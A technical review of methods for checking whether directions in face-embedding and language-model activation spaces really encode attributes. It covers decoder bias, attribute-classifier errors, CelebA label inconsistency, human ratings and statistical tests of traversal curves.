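The dataset made such accidents likely. Its pictures fell into only about 40 clusters, each describable by a single word such as "airplane" or "giraffe", and the training and test pictures overlapped heavily. A system could do well by guessing the cluster and letting the generator invent the rest. The researchers compared the features predicted from real brain activity with the true features of the test picture and of 8,859 training pictures. The test picture was the closest match almost 0% of the time. With a different dataset, the systems produced realistic images even when the person had seen a simple geometric shape.

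Another problem arises when a decoder's input differs from its training data. In the review *Seeing Without Seeing*, Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) compare published results for five decoders on pictures that people saw and pictures they only imagined. Accuracy was 5.9 to 26.1 percentage points lower for the imagined pictures, and the ranking of the methods changed. They explain that if the signal is uninformative, the decoder can produce a typical member of a category that still looks photorealistic. A face decoder may do something similar with an embedding that has moved outside the range of real faces.

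How much a realistic picture proves depends on how often the system would produce one without the right information. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, express this as a ratio:

Λ = P(convincing | genuine) / P(convincing | not genuine)

In their illustration, 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look realistic, which gives Λ ≈ 1.06. A realistic picture would therefore hardly change the odds that the reconstruction is genuine. They also point out that processing after the measurement cannot add information about the target, so a sharper decoder makes a traversal look better but doesn't make it stronger evidence.

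The comparison with brain activity has limits, because an unmoved face embedding contains far more information about a face than a brain scan contains about a picture, and good decoders recover much of it. But face decoders have an even narrower range of outputs than brain decoders, since they nearly always produce a face. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) reconstructed faces even from partial embeddings, which is another reason not to treat a realistic face as proof that the embedding specified every feature in it.

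### Comparing with the inversion

Shirakawa and colleagues also ran what they call a recovery check. They gave the generators the true features of each test picture, which is what a perfect reading of brain activity would have supplied. The text-guided systems still produced pictures that had the right kind of content but did not look much like the originals, so perfect readings would not have been enough to produce faithful pictures.

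For faces, the inversion serves the same purpose. Suppose the classifier's probability of blond hair is 0.90 for a photograph of a blonde woman, 0.60 for her inversion, and 0.55 for the face decoded from her moved embedding. The decoder lowered the probability by 0.30, and the move lowered it by only another 0.05. Comparing the final face with the photograph would wrongly attribute the whole drop of 0.35 to the move.

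The inversion also shows which attributes we can test with a given decoder. If glasses disappear whenever a face is decoded, a traversal cannot show whether a direction removes glasses. Reporting how well each attribute agrees between photographs and their inversions would identify the attributes with this problem.

### Encoding the decoded face again

A decoder may carry out only part of an intended move. A researcher can check this by passing the decoded face back through the recogniser and seeing where its new embedding lies. Suppose the move was meant to raise the cosine with the direction from 0.20 to 0.77. If the face decoded from the original embedding comes back at 0.18 and the face decoded from the moved embedding at 0.45, the cosine has risen by 0.27 instead of 0.57, a little under half the intended change. If longer steps bring no further increase, the decoder has probably reached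 its limit, and later points on the curve provide little evidence about the direction.

The choice of recogniser matters here. Kansy and colleagues took pairs of photographs of the same person, replaced one photograph with a face decoded from its embedding, and tested how accurately two recognisers matched faces. These are the results on LFW, a standard set of face pairs:

| Source of the replaced image | Accuracy with ArcFace | Accuracy with FaceNet |
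|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | 99.83% | 99.65% |
| StyleGAN search, which optimises similarity under FaceNet | 82.43% | 95.45% |
| Gaussian sampling, which optimises similarity under ArcFace | 89.10% | 75.07% |
| Kansy and colleagues' decoder, FaceNet embeddings | 97.65% | 98.98% |
| Kansy and colleagues' decoder, InsightFace embeddings | 99.20% | 96.02% |

The two optimising methods scored 13 to 14 points higher with the recogniser they had optimised for, so part of their apparent success came from fitting one network's measure of similarity. Realism can also mislead. People ranked the faces from StyleGAN search as the most realistic of five sets, but ranked those from both versions of Kansy and colleagues' decoder higher for resemblance to the right person.

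In a starker example from brain decoding, Kamitani and Shirakawa describe images built from predicted CLIP features. Comparing features in that same space identified which of two pictures each image matched about 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing, but comparing pixels did little better than chance. A decoded face should therefore go back through the original recogniser, to check that its embedding moved as intended, and through an independent one, to check that the resemblance isn't specific to the first.

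Re-encoding a decoded face shows whether the move survived decoding. Even a perfect result, though, can't rule out the main worry about the decoder, which is that it supplied attributes the embedding didn't. If a recogniser ignores hair colour, for example, the face will return to the intended embedding whether the decoder gave it blond hair or brown.

### Choosing decoders and strengths in advance

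A second decoder can help with that worry if it makes different mistakes. Two decoders trained on the same celebrity photographs may both give certain face shapes blond hair, so their agreement would be little more evidence than a single result. Kamitani and Shirakawa make the same point about evidence in general. Successes that share a model or a shortcut are correlated, so counting them separately overstates the evidence. A decoder trained on photographs with a different mix of hair colours would be a better test than one that differs only in its architecture.

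Researchers should also set the range of strengths before looking at the pictures. Serna tuned each step until the face looked plausible for some published images. This is a much milder fault than choosing the best of five by comparison with the right answer, but it still hides how often the standard step fails, and it moves different faces by different amounts. In their work on diffusion models, Zhang and colleagues instead drew every strength from a range fixed before training.

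A researcher can use real embeddings to set the range, by measuring the cosine between the direction and each of several thousand unmoved face embeddings, then limiting the traversal to the interval that contains, say, 99% of those cosines. Each step can then target a particular cosine within that interval, so that it brings every face to the same value. (Comparing directions raises the separate problem of matching how far to move along each.) The effects will be smaller than those of a half-step, so the test will need more faces to detect them, but the decoder will receive embeddings much closer to those it was trained on.

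## Whether the attribute classifier can be trusted

Every point on a traversal curve comes from an attribute classifier, so the classifier's errors affect the curve. Averaging over more faces doesn't remove an error that the classifier makes on most of them, and some of these errors produce a curve that looks just like one from a successful traversal.

### Probabilities and logits

The classifier converts its logit ℓ, which can be any number, into a probability with this formula:

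p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The further the logit is from 0, the less the probability responds to a change in it. Each row below shows a rise of 3 logits, which multiplies the odds of the attribute by about 20.

| Logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| −6 to −3 | 0.002 | 0.05 |
| −1 to 2 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.95 | 0.998 |

On a graph that runs from 0 to 1, the top and bottom rows would look almost flat. This matters most when someone reports that an off-target attribute stayed the same. Serna plotted probabilities and described Wearing Hat as stable while faces moved towards the group of white blonde women. Few people in CelebA wear hats, so the probability presumably started near 0, where even a large rise in the logit would hardly show.

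The same change in a classifier's logit changes the probability more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. A rise of 0.3 logits takes a probability from 0.50 to 0.57, but from 0.0025 only to 0.0033. *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a related effect in face generators trained on CelebA, using one classifier to label both real and generated faces. The average difference between the two sets in the share of faces with an attribute was as low as 0.71 percentage points for attributes that are close to yes-or-no, but never below 3.25 points for attributes that lie on a spectrum. The paper found that the classifier's threshold for spectrum attributes falls in a region where many images lie, so a slight shift in the logits changes many labels. Age lies on a spectrum and wearing a hat mostly doesn't, so a traversal could seem to affect Young more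 than Wearing Hat even if both logits moved equally.

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, recommend measuring changes in a classifier's logits rather than its probabilities. They edited faces by altering single numbers inside the generator StyleGAN2 and scored the results with 40 classifiers trained on CelebA. Light and heavy lipstick on a woman gave nearly the same probability but clearly different logits. To put attributes on a common scale, they divided each change by the standard deviation of that attribute's logits over 500,000 generated faces.

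Logits, on the other hand, can suggest a visible change where there is none. If a hat logit rises from −6 to −3, the probability is still only 0.05, and the cause may be a change in the hair that faintly resembles a brim. The rise is a reason to look at the pictures, but it doesn't show that hats have appeared. Reporting both logits and probabilities lets readers spot changes that probabilities alone would hide, without mistaking every one for a visible effect.

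### Correlations the classifier has learned

The appendix to *StyleSpace Analysis* shows faces that the classifiers get wrong. The lipstick classifier typically detects lipstick on a woman but may miss strong lipstick on a man. The grey-hair classifier works for men but may miss grey hair on a woman. These attributes were correlated with sex in the training photographs, and the classifiers learned the correlation.

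Measuring the change from the inversion removes part of this error. The man's lipstick score may start on the wrong side of the threshold, but adding lipstick still moves it the right way. But the lipstick logit may still rise when a direction makes his face more feminine without adding any lipstick. The curve would then look like evidence of entanglement in the embedding space, even though the entanglement is in the classifier.

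In Serna's curves for the blonde group, the scores for Blond Hair, Young, Female and White all rose with positive strengths, but some of these curves may partly duplicate one another. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman list gender among the attributes related to blond hair, and a classifier trained on CelebA may well raise its score for Female when only the hair has changed.

### Errors in the labels

Most face-attribute classifiers in this literature learn from CelebA's labels, which a commercial labelling company supplied. CelebA's creators published neither definitions of the attributes nor an estimate of the error rate. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, tested the labels by having two people independently label 1,000 of the photographs. They also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the dataset, which should have identical labels,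 and counted the contradictions. The last column adjusts that count for how common the attribute is, so that 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means labels assigned at random.

| Attribute | Photographs on which two people disagreed, out of 1,000 | Duplicate pairs with contradictory labels, out of 5,068 | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 | 0.005 |
| Wearing Hat | 14 | 12 | 0.045 |
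| Blond Hair | 101 | 112 | 0.083 |
| Young | 169 | 190 | 0.097 |
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 343 | 0.136 |
| Pointy Nose | 490 | 860 | 0.425 |

The two people agreed on at least 95% of the photographs for only 12 of the 40 attributes. People agree no better than chance about which noses are pointy, so there is no firm standard for judging whether a traversal makes noses pointier.

Two people who relabel images for High Cheekbones agree no better than chance, yet CelebA's own labels are fairly consistent across duplicates, so the company's staff must have followed some rule. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman note that the attribute correlates with smiling, since a smile lifts the cheeks. A classifier for high cheekbones may therefore partly detect smiles, in which case anyone who reads its curve as a measure of cheekbones alone would be misled.

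Even the attributes that people can label consistently have errors in CelebA, and these errors are lopsided. When Wu, Bezold and colleagues checked at least 500 photographs for each value of those attributes, 43% of the faces labelled bald were not bald, while only 0.4% of those labelled not bald were bald. Among faces whose labels implied a beard, 39% had none. A classifier trained on lopsided errors can learn a different boundary, perhaps one that counts a high forehead as baldness, whereas errors spread evenly over both values would mostly blur its output. When the researchers corrected the labels for a slightly open mouth, a classifier trained on the corrected labels was more accurate than one trained on the originals and behaved substantially differently.

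### One classifier in two roles

A classifier that was used to find a direction is a poor test of it. For each of 26 attributes, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman used a classifier to pick 1,000 generated faces that strongly showed the attribute. They compared the internal settings of those faces with the average over all faces to find the setting that controls the attribute, then used the same classifier to measure the edits.

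If the lipstick classifier responds to femininity, the faces it scores highest for lipstick will mostly be feminine. The control found from them may make faces more feminine, which will also raise the lipstick score. The target curve rises whether the control adds lipstick or femininity, because the same error affects both the search and the score. In this study the target score couldn't serve as evidence, since the researchers adjusted each edit until the target logit had changed by a fixed amount. They did this to compare how much different methods disturb other attributes, which is reasonable.

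To guard against circularity, the researchers examined the 30 highest-ranked settings for each attribute by eye. They accepted a clean control for 16 of the 26 attributes and found none for the other ten, including Young and High Cheekbones. They also noted that their control for earrings was entangled with gender.

LatentAlign avoids this circularity because Serna found the directions without an attribute classifier. A weaker form remains because the classifier and both decoders were trained on CelebA photographs. If a decoder has learned to draw blond hair on certain faces and the classifier has learned to predict it on those faces, their outputs would agree for reasons unrelated to the direction. A second classifier trained on the same labels would not fix this, since it would probably make the same mistakes.

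### Scores that change when the face does not

A classifier can also respond to differences that people don't notice. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman made copies of generated faces that differed only in the random fine texture of hair, skin and background, and the classifier's logits still changed slightly. They used these copies as a control group to distinguish the effect of an edit from the classifier's noise.

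Noise of this kind is small and, unlike a systematic response, should mostly cancel out over many faces. The closest thing to a measured case of a systematic response comes from Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*. They trained a smile classifier on CelebA, with 89.3% accuracy, and a separate face generator. They found directions for attributes such as youth, blond hair and heavy make-up by fitting a linear classifier to the generator's latent vectors. To keep smiles out of the directions, they made the proportion of smiling faces the same among faces with and without each attribute.

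Moving faces along these directions changed the smile classifier's output roughly in proportion to the traversal strength. The effect was larger for faces with starting probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7, near the threshold. In the examples, the prediction flipped between "smiling" and "not smiling" while the mouth looked nearly identical. Someone using this classifier to test an unnamed direction might therefore have wrongly called it a smile direction.

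The weak point is that Denton and colleagues judged the mouths themselves by looking at the pictures, and left ratings by a larger group of people to future work. They may have missed small changes around the eyes or cheeks that are part of a smile.

The classifier's error rates on real photographs give some independent support, because no generator was involved. It wrongly found a smile in 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up, compared with 12.3% of those without it. It missed 4.1% of smiles on faces with heavy make-up and 9.8% of smiles on faces without it. Both differences fit a classifier that treats make-up as a sign of smiling, although other features that go with make-up in CelebA could also produce them.

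### One curve and two unknowns

Denton and colleagues measured the average change in the classifier's output:

S = average of [ f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)) ]

where z is the generator's random vector, G is the generator, d is the direction and f is the classifier's probability. Replace z with a face-recognition embedding and G with a decoder, and this is the height of a traversal curve at one strength. The same number supports two opposite arguments. To find bias in a classifier, a researcher takes it for granted that d changes only make-up, so any change in the smile score is the classifier's fault. To find the meaning of a direction, a researcher takes it for granted that f measures smiling correctly, so the same change shows that d stands for smiling.

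The curve can't establish both conclusions or show which assumption is wrong. Collecting more faces only makes the estimate of S more precise. Denton and colleagues lean towards the first reading but acknowledge that a large S might instead mean that the two images differ in ways unrelated to the intended attribute. Their make-up direction, for example, often changed the hair as well.

They propose a second measurement, which is to show people the images from before and after the move and ask whether they see a difference in a given attribute. In the formula, human judgement takes the place of f while G and d stay the same. Combining the two measurements separates cases that look alike on the curve:

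| | Classifier's score rises | Classifier's score stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| People see more of the attribute | The direction changes the attribute in the decoded image | The classifier misses the change, as with lipstick on a man |
| People see no difference | The classifier is responding to something else | The direction has no detectable effect on the attribute |

Human raters can only judge what the decoder drew, so their agreement doesn't show that the embedding specified it. They also can't settle questions about attributes they disagree on, such as pointy noses.

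### Matched faces, with people as the measure

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, based their study on human ratings. They wanted to know why gender classifiers make more errors on some people than on others. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had earlier tested commercial systems on portraits of members of six national parliaments and found the highest error rates for women with dark skin. Their study was observational, meaning that it used faces as they occurred. In the portraits, skin tone was correlated with other attributes. For example, almost no light-skinned women had short hair.

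To separate the attributes, Balakrishnan and colleagues generated matched sets of faces:

1. They generated 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2 and had people rate each one for gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up, smiling and how fake it looked.
2. From these ratings they fitted a direction for each attribute. They avoided using a classifier here because its biases would have leaked into the directions.
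3. They adjusted each direction so that moving along it would not change the predicted values of the other attributes. Before this step, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.
4. Starting from 1,000 random points, they generated a grid of eight faces each, with every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance.
5. They had people rate all 8,000 of these faces too, with five ratings per attribute, and used the ratings in place of the intended values.

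The last step matters because the directions didn't always produce the intended attribute. In one grid, people saw a man where the generator should have produced a woman. An analysis based on the intended values would have counted a classifier's answer of "male" as an error. The researchers also removed faces that looked fake or had ambiguous attributes, and then children and teenagers, which left 5,335 faces.

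They trained two gender classifiers, one on CelebA and one on FairFace, a dataset designed to be more balanced. On their copy of the parliamentary portraits, both did much worse on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. On the matched faces, skin tone had a negligible effect on errors, which depended instead on gender, hair length, age, facial hair and make-up. Short-haired women were particularly difficult to classify. They argue that the classifiers judged gender partly by hair length, and that in the portraits this looked like an effect of skin tone.

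The matched faces suggest adding short-haired women and long-haired men of every skin tone to the training data, whereas the portraits suggest adding more dark-skinned women. The higher error rate for dark-skinned women in the portraits is still real, but its explanation has changed. The new explanation applies to two classifiers that the researchers trained themselves and may not hold for the commercial ones.

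Rating every image also exposed side effects that the adjusted directions still had. Lengthening a man's hair often gave him a beard, which could have made him easier to classify as male and hidden the effect of the hair. Because people had rated facial hair, the researchers could control for it in a regression that estimated each attribute's effect with the others held fixed. This works only for attributes that people were asked to rate. The researchers had not asked about earrings, and only later noticed that turning dark-skinned men into women tended to add them.

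Human ratings are less expensive than they might seem. The 520,000 ratings took about ten hours to collect and cost roughly $6,200 in payments to raters, at 1.2 cents per rating. Testing one direction takes far fewer ratings.

*Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* extended the approach to recognition but used people at a different stage. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan labelled 100,000 generated faces with public classifiers and fitted their directions for race and gender to those labels, accepting that the labels might be biased. Nine people then rated each attribute of each finished image. Their ratings of age and expression followed the intended changes, which a classifier with the same bias as the directions could not have established.

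A generated face has no real identity, so the researchers also needed people to judge whether two pictures showed the same person. Nine raters scored each of 48,000 pairs, and the researchers discarded the two highest and two lowest scores and averaged the other five. The same question would be useful in a traversal, where a face may become blonder by turning into someone else. The researchers concede that people recognise faces from their own demographic group more easily, and that they couldn't ensure raters came from different parts of the world. They also concede that raters may have relied on hairstyles, which tend to stay the same when pictures start from the same point in the generator's space.

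### Checking automatic judges against people

Researchers increasingly use general models as substitutes for human raters. Serna compared the five image-describing models' majority labels for RFW, which cover ten attributes, with human labels on 1,000 of the photographs. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance. For baldness, the models and the people agreed on 97.5% of the photographs. But about 92.5% of the people in RFW are not bald, so two judges who guessed at those rates would already agree about 86% of the time. That makes κ about 0.82, close to the 0.83 that Serna reports. Across the ten attributes κ ranged from 0.75 for beards to 0.97 for gender.

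These are good results, and the lowest has a harmless explanation, which is that the people counted goatees as stubble and the models didn't. The models did worse on rare categories and were unreliable on some uncommon hair colours and on Latino or Hispanic ancestry. The overall figures barely reflect this because so few photographs are involved. Someone testing a direction for a rare attribute would need to check the classifier's accuracy on that attribute separately.

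More importantly, this check doesn't cover the traversal curves. Serna validated the image-describing models on real photographs, but scored the decoded faces with the classifier trained on CelebA. Serna reports no comparison between those scores and human ratings of the same faces. A classifier that works on photographs may fail on faces decoded from embeddings far outside the usual range.

Even a classifier with high overall agreement with people can produce a false slope if its errors grow with traversal strength. For example, a classifier might agree with people on 95% of the inversions, 75% of the faces at the largest strength, and 85% overall. If all its errors are labelling hair blond when people don't, the share of faces it labels blond will rise by 20 percentage points more than the share people do. Researchers should therefore compare the classifier with human ratings at each strength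 separately.

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) set a standard for their automatic judge in advance. As part of a wider audit of steering, they tested whether a direction meant to make language models more truthful led the models to correct users' false statements. Three people rated 1,368 answers and agreed almost completely. The judge, a Gemma language model, had to match their ratings with a macro-F1 of at least 0.80. F1 combines the share of a judge's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-F1 averages this over the categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones. The judge scored 0.562, and its F1 was 0 for at least one important category.

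Luo and colleagues therefore based their conclusions on the human ratings and treated the judge's results only as descriptive. The choice of measure changed which model seemed to respond properly. According to the human ratings, steering made DeepSeek-V2-Lite correct more false statements without an unacceptable loss when the user was right, while Qwen3-14B showed no reliable improvement. Automatic scores based on the probability each model assigned to prewritten answers had instead favoured Qwen, which passed on one of the two scores. DeepSeek failed on both because it also became more likely to contradict users who were right. The tests used only 64 facts and different kinds of answer, so the scoring may not fully explain the disagreement.

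A face traversal could use the same safeguard. For a basic check, it would be enough to have people rate a few hundred decoded faces, spread evenly over the traversal strengths and shown in random order, without knowing how far each embedding was moved. If the classifier's agreement with these ratings falls below a level set beforehand, the researcher can still plot the human ratings.

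## Does the target attribute change steadily?

The average blond-hair score can rise smoothly along a traversal while many individual faces become less blond. Almost any direction also changes the score steadily if the moves are short, so a smooth rise is easier to get than it looks.

### One face and the average of many

Let sᵢ(α) be the classifier's logit for face i after a move of strength α. The attribute changes monotonically for that face if sᵢ(α) never falls as α increases. It changes monotonically on average if the mean logit over all faces never falls. If every face's logit rises, the mean rises too, but the mean can also rise while the logits for some faces fall.

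Suppose the logit rises by 1 per step for 70 faces and falls by 1 per step for the other 30. The mean logit then rises by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 at every step. If all 100 faces start at a probability of 0.50, the average probability rises to 0.59, 0.65 and 0.68 over three steps, which looks like a modest success. The average would also have reached 0.68 if every face's logit had risen by a total of 0.76.

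An average can also make sudden changes look gradual. If each face flips from brown hair to blond at one strength, and that strength differs from face to face, the average rises gradually even though no face has light brown hair at any point. Drawing a few dozen individual curves faintly behind the average would show both problems.

### Measuring the trend

One simple measure is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a single input's scores. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used it in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* to study language models answering multiple-choice questions. They added a steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that showed the target behaviour. They then fitted a line to the seven differences.

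Spearman's rank correlation replaces the strengths and the scores with their ranks before correlating them. It is 1 if the score rises at every step and −1 if it falls at every step, however small the changes are. The table compares the two measures on invented logits at strengths −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Logits at the seven strengths | Slope | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
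| −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, −3 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The rank correlation is the same for a rise of 6 logits and a rise of 0.06. It is also high for a curve that is flat on the whole negative side. The slope is larger for a curve with a single jump at the end than for that one-sided curve. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) guards against tiny effects by requiring a minimum effect size as well as a minimum rank correlation. But it averages scores over many questions before computing the rank correlation, and averaging the 70 rising and 30 falling faces in the same way would give a rank correlation of 1.

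A researcher can catch that case by reporting the share of inputs that move the wrong way (those with a negative slope). Here that share is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 39%.

A trend test shows whether the average slope differs from zero by more than chance would explain. The 100 slopes in the example have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.92, which gives a standard error of 0.092 and a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.58. The interval is well above zero even though nearly a third of the faces have negative slopes, so the test can't replace the share of faces that change in the expected direction.

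The calculation uses one slope per face. Testing 100 faces at seven strengths produces 700 scores, but the seven scores for each face depend on each other, and treating them as 700 separate faces can make the confidence interval much too narrow. Bootstrapping avoids this if it resamples whole inputs. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) resampled the test items 10,000 times and kept each item's results together. For faces, each draw should include all seven of a face's scores. If several photographs show the same person, the researcher should resample people instead.

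The attribute can dip in the middle even if its average slope is positive. To test for steadiness, the researcher can compute the average change between each pair of neighbouring strengths and require every confidence interval to lie above zero. A curve that flattens at its ends will fail this test, so the test only makes sense over a range of strengths chosen beforehand.

### Why a steady rise is weak evidence

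Treat the decoder and the classifier as a single function s that turns an embedding into a logit. If s is smooth, then for an embedding e and a unit direction v

s(e + αv) = s(e) + α(v·∇s) + ½α²(vᵀHv) + …

The gradient ∇s points in the direction in which the logit rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. H, the Hessian, records how the gradient changes from place to place. When α is small, the α² term is much smaller than the α term, which leaves

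change in logit ≈ α(v·∇s) = α‖∇s‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between v and the gradient. Unless they are exactly at right angles, the logit rises or falls in a straight line. Nothing in the derivation requires v to stand for an attribute. The same relation holds far from faces: *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026) applies it to a neural network for particle physics, to predict how far steering shifts the mass peak of the Z boson.

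Tan and colleagues make a similar argument about language models. Most earlier support for linear directions, they write, came from tests on data like that used to find the direction. In their view this shows only local linearity, which every continuous function has over a small enough range. (Strictly, the function has to be differentiable.)

A random direction in 512 dimensions typically has a cosine of about ±0.044 with the gradient. Suppose the gradient is one logit per unit, curvature is negligible, and α = 3, a fairly long step in a face generator's latent space. A step along the gradient then adds 3 logits, which raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.95. A step in a random direction typically adds or removes 0.13 logits, which changes that probability by about 0.03.

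Nobody would notice a change of 0.03 in the target attribute in a picture, but averaging over 1,000 faces can make it statistically clear. If the change varies between faces with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average is 0.2/√1000, or about 0.006, so the average change is about five times its standard error. A trend test would then give a highly significant result for a randomly chosen direction.

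The example assumes that the gradient is the same for every face. If it varies, the average slope depends on the average gradient, which is shorter than a typical individual gradient, so a random direction has a smaller effect. In real networks, a random direction can also have a larger effect than estimated. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a random direction had a normalised effect of 0.175 in a Qwen model, about a third of the 0.544 for a direction of the same length meant to make the model perform a task. However, the added vectors were much larger than the model's natural activation changes, so the first-order formula may not apply.

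A steady rise over a long range is better evidence than one over a short range. Keeping the α² term, the curve turns round at

α = −(v·∇s) / (vᵀHv)

If vᵀHv is −0.1 for both directions, the score peaks at α = 10 along the aligned direction, but at α = 0.44 along a random one with v·∇s = 0.044. However, *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that in language models this curvature depends mainly on the layers after the steered one, and less on which behaviour the researcher scores. The range of α over which the score changes steadily may therefore depend partly on the network, regardless of what the direction represents.

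Experimenters also need to fix the direction's sign before they see the curve. About half of all random directions lower the score, and reversing them afterwards would turn each fall into a rise. Reversal could also hide a real failure. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* describes directions that separate texts with a concept from texts without it very well, yet reliably suppress the concept when added to the model's activations, so the score falls steadily instead of rising.

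The size of the change therefore matters as much as its shape, and judging it requires a natural unit of movement along the direction. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) scales each direction to the model's observed spread for that concept on real inputs, and measures the slope over strengths from −1 to 1. For hair, one unit could be the distance along the direction between typical non-blond and typical blond embeddings. If moving a face that far closes only a twentieth of the gap between the two groups' average logits, the direction is a poor candidate for blond hair, even if the logit rises in a straight line.

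### Inputs that move the wrong way

The most thorough results on individual inputs come from language models. Tan and colleagues tested steering vectors on 40 datasets in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Most of the datasets were about a particular opinion or trait, such as a wish to gain power. They computed each vector as the average difference between activations for answers with and without the behaviour. Slopes varied widely between questions in every dataset, and in several datasets almost half of the questions had negative slopes. In some datasets the questions formed two clusters, one where steering worked as intended and one where it had the opposite effect.

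Part of the variation had a trivial cause. The answer showing the behaviour was sometimes A and sometimes B, or sometimes "Yes" and sometimes "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels when they computed the vectors, but steering still worked better towards one label than the other, and the favoured label differed between datasets. This bias accounted for much of the variation in some datasets and little in others.

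A face direction could have the same weakness. Balancing men and women in the photographs, as White did for the smile vector, keeps sex out of the average difference, but the direction may still work better on women than on men. Comparing the slopes for men and women would show whether it does.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, measured the problem on 36 of these datasets with Llama 2. They applied each vector once, at strength 1, and counted the questions on which the logit difference fell. It fell on about a third of questions overall, and on between 3% and 50% in individual datasets. An irrelevant direction that nudged scores up and down at random would give roughly 50%. The count treats a fall of 0.01 logits the same as a fall of 3, so it is best to show the distribution of changes beside it.

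They also built vectors for the same behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. Some pairs were almost at right angles, with a cosine as low as 0.07, yet the vectors from all seven kinds raised the average score and none was clearly best. A rising average is therefore not enough to identify one direction as the right one.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis that extends this work, looked for properties of the activations that predict reliability. Even in the six datasets that responded best, where the average gain was 2 to 3 logits, between 9.5% and 22.5% of the questions went the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt. Two properties predicted which datasets did better:

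- **Directional agreement.** For each question, Braun subtracted the activation for the answer without the behaviour from the activation for the answer with it, and took the cosine between this difference and the steering vector. A high average cosine means that one direction describes most questions fairly well.
- **Separability.** Braun projected the activations onto the steering direction and computed d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √(½(σ₊² + σ₋²)), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each group's projections. A high d′ means that the groups barely overlap.

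Datasets that scored higher on these measures had larger average effects and fewer questions that went the wrong way. The individual differences were about twice as long as the average difference in the most responsive datasets and more than four times as long in the least responsive, because differences that point in conflicting directions cancel out when averaged. Their lengths varied little within a dataset, so their cosines with the average difference averaged about 0.5 in the most responsive datasets and less than 0.25 in the least responsive.

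Braun warns that these are correlations from a single model, and one result in the thesis is evidence against a simple causal reading. Adding instructions or worked examples to the prompts made the individual differences agree much more closely but did not make steering more reliable. The shared instruction text probably added the same shift to every difference, which raised the agreement without improving the match to the behaviour. The test format may also have favoured the plainer prompts.

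A linear classifier can separate the two groups of activations almost completely even where steering works badly, as in Xun's experiments. A researcher with pictures of the same people's faces before and after a change of hair colour could compute directional agreement before decoding anything, much as Leroy and colleagues did with their invariance energy.

The variation has other possible explanations. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) proposes that each input has its own axis for a concept, so the effect of a shared vector depends on its angle to that axis. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failed prompts into types. The most common type, which it calls "wrong direction", consists of prompts that start on the negative side of the steering direction. These prompts may move the right way and still fall short of the target,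 so a low success rate doesn't by itself mean that inputs are moving backwards.

### Curves that flatten or turn

A curve that isn't steady doesn't necessarily mean that the direction is meaningless. These are common causes, with a check for each:

| Cause | Usual shape | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities near 0 or 1 | Flat at one end | Plot the logits |
| Faces that already have the attribute | Flat for positive strengths | Split the faces by their starting score |
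| An attribute that follows a curved path | Levels off or turns back | Fit a new direction partway along and see whether the rise resumes |
| Output that breaks down | Sudden drop after a rise | Measure realism or coherence at every strength |
| A score that covers only part of the attribute | Hump | Score the broader attribute too |

For a single face, saturation can flatten a curve but can't reverse it, because a higher logit always gives a higher probability. Saturation therefore can't explain why one face would look younger after moves in both directions. Across several faces, however, the average probability can fall even when the mean logit rises. For example, if 70 faces start at a logit of 5 and rise by 1, while 30 start at 0 and fall by 1, the mean logit rises by 0.4 but the average probability drops from 0.85 to 0.78.

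When the starting faces already have the attribute, the test should instead start with faces of intermediate score and move the same ones in both directions. Methods that adapt the steering strength to each input complicate this check. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) weakens the steering when an activation already matches the desired behaviour. This is sensible for controlling a model, but it flattens part of the curve, so a test should plot the distance each input actually moved.

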